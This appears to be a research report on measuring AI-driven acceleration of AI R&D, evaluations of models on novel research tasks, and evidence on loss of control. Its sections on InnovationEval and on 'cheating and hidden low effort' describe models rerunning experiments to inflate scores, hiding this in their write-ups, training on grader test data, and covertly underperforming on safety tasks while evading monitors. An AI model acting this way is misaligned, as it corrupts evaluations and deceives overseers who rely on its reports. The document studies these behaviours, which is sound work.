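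For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried breakpoints at the three preceding models and found that the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the break as before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the index rose by 15.5 points per year before the break and 28.8 after. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the figures were 15.7 and 67.4. The trend line after the Opus 4.6 break includes only two models, so the highest ratio depends almost entirely on one new score.

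### Where the uncertainty comes from

That score was itself uncertain, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Near the top of the curve, small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. On the easy test in the example above, the gap between 99% and 99.5% corresponds to 0.17 units of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, so half a percentage point is almost four months of progress. A few ambiguous questions could easily move a score that much.

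The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it, and Anthropic called this choice its greatest uncertainty. It used whichever benchmarks its staff already tracked. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding information. A company that tracks five coding tests and one test of long-term judgement would therefore have an index that mostly measures coding.

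Anthropic refitted the index many times, leaving out some benchmarks or models. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable under these checks, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method used. Both can be true if the bend always appeared but was sometimes much smaller. Only eight models up to Opus 4.6 had set records, too few to tell whether Mythos Preview was the start of a new trend or a single large step.

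### What a straight line would have shown

Anthropic treats the index mainly as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration. It reasons that if overall progress has not accelerated, AI can't be accelerating it. Any acceleration would have to be investigated to find its cause.

The first half of this argument is good, but it overlooks the possibility that AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose that progress used to run at 14 points a year without help from AI, and that good ideas then become so scarce that human researchers manage only 7. If AI adds another 7, the line stays straight even though AI has doubled the pace that people could achieve alone. But progress from everything else would have to halve to hide a doubling, which is unlikely within a few months. A straight line would therefore still have been fairly strong evidence against a doubling, though it could not have ruled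 out a smaller contribution from AI.

A bend is much weaker evidence for acceleration than the lack of one is against it. Ho and colleagues ran their own version of the test on simulated data that contained no acceleration, and it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. Suppose the prior chance of a real acceleration is 20% and the test catches 95% of real ones. A positive result then raises the chance to only about 38%, while a negative result lowers it to 2%.

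Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than automated research. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the faster trend to reasoning models and the changes in training that came with them. People developed those methods, so the pace of progress had already nearly doubled once without crossing the kind of threshold Anthropic has in mind.

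### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling. The most direct was that the people responsible for the identifiable gains told Anthropic in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the reason it could least support in public, because the advances were secret, but it gave outside reviewers more detail. The reason is plausible, though researchers may misjudge how much a tool contributed to their own discoveries.

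Another reason was that the bend reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI that contributed to that work was an older model. This is correct, and it means the index can't test the model under assessment. But it is hardly reassuring. If older and weaker models had doubled the pace of research, the company would have crossed its threshold before Mythos Preview existed, and the new model would presumably speed research up further.

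Anthropic also argued that productivity gains from AI were too small to double its progress. Its technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and Anthropic calculated that doubling progress would require an uplift roughly ten times larger. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts the survey figure. It thinks AI was very unlikely to have been as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

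The bigger disagreement is over how much uplift a doubling requires. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, arrives at a much lower figure than Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that overall progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods.

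Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra concludes that labour must speed up 4 to 9 times to produce a doubling. The figure rises to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The staff's estimate of 4 is at the bottom of this range, whereas Anthropic calculates that they would have needed about 40. Cotra's other assumptions give 40 only if labour counts for 25–30% of the work of finding better methods instead of half, since 40 to the power of 0.25 is about 2.5. The system card gives no figure for this share, so readers can't judge whether Anthropic's assumption is reasonable.

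Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan, which people mistook for a discovery. Anthropic noted that this check covers only claims that somebody made. It would miss hundreds of small improvements that nobody thought worth reporting, which could add up to a large acceleration.

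Anthropic did not base its decision mainly on the index. Its staff used Mythos Preview every day, and the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. In one example, the model finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a better measurement by chance. Outside testers also gave it an unpublished research task. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

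In its review of the February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. That objection also applies here. In April Anthropic considered this possibility but called it unlikely by default. A model that is a poor substitute for a senior researcher may still save that researcher most of their working week.

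### From April to October

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It scored about one point above the earlier trend line on the AECI, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead. This was consistent with the view that Mythos Preview was a single large step, but it was not conclusive, because Opus 4.7 did not set a record and so did not affect the slope ratio.

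In July Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. It judged the model's research abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos 5 and again thought the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic stated in its August public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, and that it had become less confident that the speed had not doubled. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products.

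Anthropic was even less certain in a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless with this much uncertainty, yet the public wording made it sound like a finding.

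In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The estimates kept rising in the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from a later card for Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. He notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument hard to defend.

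### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the scores of unreleased models public. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

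METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

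The main figure is close to the lowest ratio in the Mythos Preview card, the one with a breakpoint in November 2025. The ratio of 4.3 did not last, which is to be expected of a slope fitted to two models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Researchers told METR about "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon.

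These findings partly support Anthropic's April judgement. Human research may well have caused much of the bend that led to Mythos Preview, but within about six months AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing acceleration. The index could not have shown this in April because it measures only past progress. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting that AI sped up their work about twelvefold. That is close to the tenfold speed-up that Cotra's model requires and well below the roughly fortyfold speed-up that Anthropic's calculation implied. If both METR's estimate and the staff's reports are roughly right, Anthropic set the required speed-up too high.

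Outsiders can't easily judge how far METR relied on benchmarks. The published measurement of pace comes almost entirely from benchmarks and covers well-specified tasks. Benchmarks can't support the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, because scores would be the same whoever did the research. METR used other evidence for that claim, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep confidential information from helping other developers. That is understandable, but it means outsiders can examine only the weaker part of the case and have to trust METR on the rest.

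Some details of the project support METR's independence, while others raise doubts about it. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the work, declined it, and had a colleague without that conflict review the analysis. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

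### Why different indices give different answers

Including other developers' models lowered METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have received scores that were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, in which case 1.4 would be too low. These explanations have opposite implications for the threshold, and benchmark scores alone aren't enough to choose between them.

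Epoch AI had met a similar problem in April, when it looked for acceleration in four measures. On three of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth, built from an unusual coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts on each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not been training them for those conditions. Epoch AI warned that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

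Indices usually agree much better than this about which models are stronger. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared its index with Epoch AI's for 118 model versions and found a correlation of 0.95. The best models also improved at nearly the same rate on both indices between March 2024 and October 2026. But two indices can easily agree about models released years apart. A slope ratio depends on the last few models, which are close together in ability and have the fewest suitable benchmarks, so two indices could correlate at 0.95 overall and still disagree about whether the latest model was an advance.

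The shortage of suitable benchmarks is getting worse. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic had changed its policy again in July. By Cotra's summary, the company now meets the threshold once it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than computing power or other inputs. This is a weaker requirement than in the April system card, for which Anthropic looked for positive evidence that AI was the cause. In early November, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it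 "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought that it already had.

Anthropic decided otherwise a few days later, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR had also tested beforehand. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's judgements on biological weapons and misalignment but objected to this decision, in a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit". METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz also complains more broadly that Anthropic collects a great deal of data on each model and then decides by feel, because it doesn't specify in advance what result would count as crossing a threshold.

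Read strictly, the numbers partly support Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The confidence interval extends down to 1.5, and the estimate with all developers' models is lower still.

However, Anthropic wrote in April that it wanted the threshold to trigger in the early stages of a feedback loop, before the acceleration became extreme. Waiting until an estimate this uncertain is clearly above two makes little sense for that purpose. If the true figure were exactly two, a measurement as noisy as METR's would come out below two about half the time. Mowshowitz and Cotra therefore have the stronger argument. An early warning should trigger when a doubling is well within the estimate's range of error, as it was by November.

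## Tests on research problems the models had not seen

An index of benchmark scores can show that progress has sped up, but not whether a model could do the research by itself. A more direct test is to give the model a real research problem whose answer it has never seen. Such a problem is as new to the model as an ARC puzzle, but it comes from the field that people are worried about, so evaluators don't have to assume that skill at grids or games carries over to research.

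Anthropic used a small biology test of this kind when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished data on RNA sequences. The model had to predict how well other sequences would work and then design better ones. On average it did better than three quarters of the 57 people who had tried the same problem, though not as well as the best of them. The people had two or three hours and the model had a similar time limit, so the comparison is reasonably fair. AI research is harder to test like this because a single problem can take a team months, and few researchers would work that long just to provide a baseline.

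### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI got around this by using a problem that people had already solved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the model has never seen.

The human method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model gets a single number for each attempt. If a long program fails, that number doesn't show which line was wrong. SDPO also uses the text returned after a failure, such as an error message. The model reconsiders its attempt with this text in view, and training then shifts its original predictions towards the better-informed ones, so the model acts as its own teacher.

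Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to each develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip) and no internet access. It had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Judged generously, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and left out improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods that were not new to Sol. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%.

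Neither model's write-up gave a fair picture of these results. When the models failed to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Suppose that a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, and that the human method improves the score by five points. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so the useless method will appear to achieve about 31% of the human gain.

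Both models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was deliberate, but they conclude that a person would have to check everything such a model reports, which removes part of the benefit of using it.

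The result is good evidence that these two models could not reliably do this kind of project alone. It is weaker evidence that they were worse than human researchers, because the baseline is a published success. Most researchers who set out to invent a better training method probably don't match SDPO either. A company could also run the same agent hundreds of times and keep the best result, so even a low success rate might be useful to it. But it would need a dependable way to tell which result was best, and the agents' own reports would be little help.

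### Models that already knew the answer

Before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data were more recent and probably included the SDPO paper. Both models seemed to have memorised details of it, so the test could no longer show whether they could come up with the paper's ideas themselves.

Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper, and Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch AI ran it again and it was given the paper's text.

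When a model already has the answer, a high score is almost no evidence of invention, but a low score is more informative because lacking the idea can't explain the failure. The model must have trouble carrying the idea out, as Owen and Bye conclude. Some of the shortfall may come from the ordinary difficulty of reproducing a paper, since authors tend to know practical details that they never write down.

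This kind of contamination can happen without a leak or bad faith, because developers routinely train new models on recent papers. Epoch AI will therefore have to find a newer method for each generation of models. Each generation will then be scored on different problems, some easier than others, so it will be hard to identify a trend in the scores.

### Five insights from an unpublished project

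Problems based on unpublished research stay new to models for longer. METR gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning task based on unpublished results, according to *METR*, an online summary of METR's part in testing the model. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement the insights that Mythos Preview found.

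This result looks much better than 15% of a human gain, but the tests had different standards. Finding most of the ideas in a week-long project is easier than matching a finished research paper, and the unpublished task gave credit for each insight separately. With only five insights on one task, luck could also explain much of the difference between the two models.

But according to the summary, Mythos Preview was a poor judge of which ideas were good, did too little to test its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic staff surveyed for the model's system card similarly named taste, checking its own work, and managing ambiguous week-long tasks among its main weaknesses compared with a junior researcher.

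### Two papers graded by the people who wrote the originals

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement more fully in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper and wrote its own. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

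One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate GPU budget, and full internet access.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their scores. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The low scores are stronger evidence of poor quality than the rejections alone, because such conferences also reject most human submissions and their decisions are known to be erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

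The agents did the engineering with help only on a bug in the software around the model. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and produced complete papers. Twelve of the study's co-authors had made predictions beforehand, and nearly all who answered the question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in ones they couldn't resolve. That was too pessimistic, but the co-authors were right to doubt the papers, which they gave a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

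The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. Both started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, when they should have changed the research. Neither agent used half of its budget for the model.

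Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the results don't seem to be specific to one model or harness. The main limitation is that the reviewers had spent months on their own answers to the same questions and knew an AI had written the papers. They also reviewed only two papers. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself, which might have influenced the study. They recruited co-authors who disagreed with them, and they published the reviews, so anyone who suspects unfairness can read them.

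### METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2

Evaluators who test a model just before its release rarely have time for such projects. When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities, and couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered.

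For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. These included an open-ended research task and the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

The speedrun was also important in assessing Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) judged to be substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. It formed this view in September, before it finished its wider assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. METR took no payment and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it.

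METR was right to limit its claim to verifiable tasks, because the speedrun is the least novel problem in this section. People have long competed on it in public, so a model may have read about many of the winning techniques.

| | Novelty | How evaluators check the result | Limits | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | High for Sol and Fable 5, low for newer models | Measured gain, plus a close reading of the work | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | Gain from the published human method |
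| Unpublished task for Mythos Preview | High | Count of five known insights | A time limit | Estimated several days to a week of human work |
| Shadow evaluations | High | Long reviews by expert authors | Six days and $3,000, plus GPUs | Standard of a leading conference |
| METR on Mythos 5.2 | Low for the speedrun | Measured speed, plus METR's judgement of Anthropic's information | Short access before release (ten working days for Mythos 5.1) | Mainly the previous model |

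Unlike Dyno's test, none of these had people attempt the same problem under the same limits. The agents did best where a program could score the work. That fits the suspicion that training on checkable problems improves some research skills much more than others, although those tasks were often shorter too.

### General scores for the same models

If general scores predicted research ability, the models that led on ARC-AGI should also have led on these tests. Sol and Fable 5 are the only two models that took InnovationEval without knowing the answer. They also took part in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, an AI computing company's comparison of 18 models on a version of the speedrun. If ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 entry for GPT-5.6 refers to Sol, the results are:

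| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.78% | About 20% |
| Speedrun: gap to the human record closed | 35.9% | 81.7% |
| InnovationEval: share of the human gain | 15% | 2% |

Fable 5 did far better than Sol on the speedrun, and not only because it ran for longer. By Prime Intellect's figures, it had closed about 41% of the gap after 24 hours, compared with 19% for Sol. On InnovationEval, Sol did better. ARC-AGI-3 scores would therefore have correctly predicted the better model on the speedrun, which has a fixed measure of success, but not on InnovationEval, which poses an open problem. But this is one comparison between two models, and both essentially failed on InnovationEval.

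There are only a few other pairs. Opus 4.8, whose papers the reviewers rejected, scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Sol scored about five times as much and made the same mistakes in its shadow evaluation. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on both Anthropic's capability index and the unpublished task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that these two models again share one underlying model, so Fable 5.2's score of 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 can be compared with METR's view that Mythos 5.2 probably can't automate AI research. These six models, on four different tests, are far too few for a meaningful correlation.

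The Mythos 5.2 pair at least shows that a nearly perfect score on unfamiliar games is weak evidence that a model can fully automate research. Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them lead its capability index.

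### Cheating and hidden low effort

Even on realistic research problems, a score may be too high because the model cheated or too low because it wasn't trying.

In Anthropic's forecasting task, Mythos Preview cheated by training on the grader's test data. Anthropic had not seen this method in its research tasks before, and people examined every top-scoring run. The reruns in InnovationEval were a milder form of cheating.

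By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents tended to abandon attractive claims and report negative results. The study used a different model, but it also set a different goal. The agents wrote papers for human reviewers, so they had no single score to inflate. If this explains the lack of cheating, it partly makes up for the cost of expert review.

Low effort is harder to detect. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have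 been right for many of these tasks.

Cheating weakens rule-in evidence, because a high score may not reflect ability. Hidden low effort weakens rule-out evidence, which matters more for safety because developers use low scores to justify lighter safeguards. Low effort is also harder to detect. Evaluators have reason to inspect a surprisingly good result, and the cheat is usually somewhere in the code, whereas a low-effort attempt looks much like a failure caused by lack of ability.

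OpenAI found the gap by comparing matched tasks. If each item is independent, an evaluator using this method needs about 250 graded items under each description for a difference between 10% and 16% to reach two standard errors. The shadow evaluations consisted of five runs, including two pilots. Neither they nor InnovationEval could have detected a reduction in effort of the size that OpenAI measured.

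There is no good evidence that low effort explains the failures in these tests. OpenAI found essentially no gap in GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly both on InnovationEval and in its shadow evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of the agents that left more than half of their budget unspent, and attributed this to a poor grasp of time and resources rather than to holding back. They could be wrong, but the agents did keep revising their papers through repeated bad reviews.

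### Faster research without full automation

Even a genuine failure on these tests shows only that a model can't do the whole job, and the model may still help people work faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Fable 5, which achieved almost nothing on InnovationEval, or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. However, the program's speed was easy to measure, and the gain might be smaller on a vaguer task.

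Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that AI can do would make little difference to the whole. Their argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share *f* of the work 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/100)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
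|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 76% | 4 times |
| 90% | 9 times |

The law limits what AI can do without good judgement, but that limit may be above Anthropic's threshold. Cotra estimates that researchers' labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times to double the pace of progress. AI could achieve that by doing 76% to 90% of the work while people choose the problems and judge the results. A model that failed every test in this section might therefore still bring a company to Anthropic's threshold if engineering makes up most of the work.

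Nobody has measured that share well. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, from planning experiments to keeping large groups of chips running, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch AI's subjective estimates. The list also shows how little of the job one research problem covers. InnovationEval tests whether a model can come up with a method and try it at small scale, but not whether it can fix a huge training run that starts to go wrong.

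## A review of how well the evidence supports claims about loss of control

Evaluators can safely give a model a real research problem, but they can't safely give it a real chance to escape its developer's control. Evidence about loss of control therefore comes from experiments on parts of the problem. Uuk and colleagues collected 19 such studies and graded how well each supports the claim people draw from it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess loss of control, so regulators need to know how good this evidence is.

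The review covers eight properties that published threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. In these threat models, an AI system gathers resources and resists interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. The review makes 25 assessments, more than the number of studies, because some studies concern more than one property.

### How grades become labels

The review grades construct, content and external validity, three of the five kinds of validity in a framework that Salaudeen and colleagues published in 2025. Uuk and colleagues left out the other two. One of these, criterion validity, compares a test with an accepted standard, and no such standard exists for something like deception.

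Three of the review's authors graded every assessment independently, using a published list of questions. One question was whether memorisation could explain the result, and another was how far the test conditions differed from real use. For each kind of validity they chose one of three grades: reasonable, caution or insufficient. The majority grade stood, and in the only three-way split they settled on caution. Fixed rules then turned the three grades into a label:

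| Grades for the study | If it supports the property | If it counts against the property |
|---|---|---|
| At least two reasonable, none insufficient | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly caution, none insufficient | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any insufficient | Speculative | Speculative |

The review uses further rules to combine the studies of each property. It rates a property highly plausible only if at least one study has that rating and no study gives even weak evidence against the property. It rates a property weakly plausible if weak supporting evidence dominates, and speculative if weak evidence for and against is about evenly balanced or every study is rated speculative.

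The labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. A property that nearly every model has would still be labelled speculative if all the tests for it were bad. The review's overall verdict, that loss of control is "weakly plausible", means that some evidence supports it but has notable flaws, not that the risk is small.

### Results by property

Uuk and colleagues also estimated what stricter or more lenient raters would have concluded:

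| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Label | Strict raters | Lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2 weak, 1 speculative | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 weak | 1 weak | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal that fitted the training) | 1 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
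| Persuasion | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing facts about itself and its circumstances) | 2 weak, 1 speculative | 2 weak, 1 strong | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
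| Strategic deception | 4 weak, 2 speculative | 1 weak | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Six properties share the label "weakly plausible", although the evidence for them varies widely. Strategic deception has seven assessments, while goal misgeneralisation has one, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that the behaviour in that study was goal misgeneralisation.

External validity was the most consistent weakness: 24 assessments graded it caution, one graded it insufficient and none graded it reasonable. Grades for content validity were almost as uniform, so the studies differ mainly in construct validity.

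The lenient rating for strategic deception seems to break the review's rules. One study found weak evidence against the property, which should rule out a rating of "highly plausible". Even if the study were graded more generously, its evidence would still count against the property.

### METR's time horizons

Agency, in the review, means acting independently, making and carrying out plans, using tools and pursuing goals. Two of the three studies of it are by METR and use time horizons. To measure one, METR hires skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. It takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task, runs an AI agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results:

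chance of success = σ(*β* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ again turns a number into a probability. The time horizon is *h*, because a task of exactly that length gives a chance of 50%. For an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
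|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. When agents succeed at these tasks, they usually finish several times faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

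METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The first estimates in the table come from that revision. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the one for GPT-5.6 Sol from eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), and the one for GPT-6 Astra from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

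| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, or over 270 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | – |

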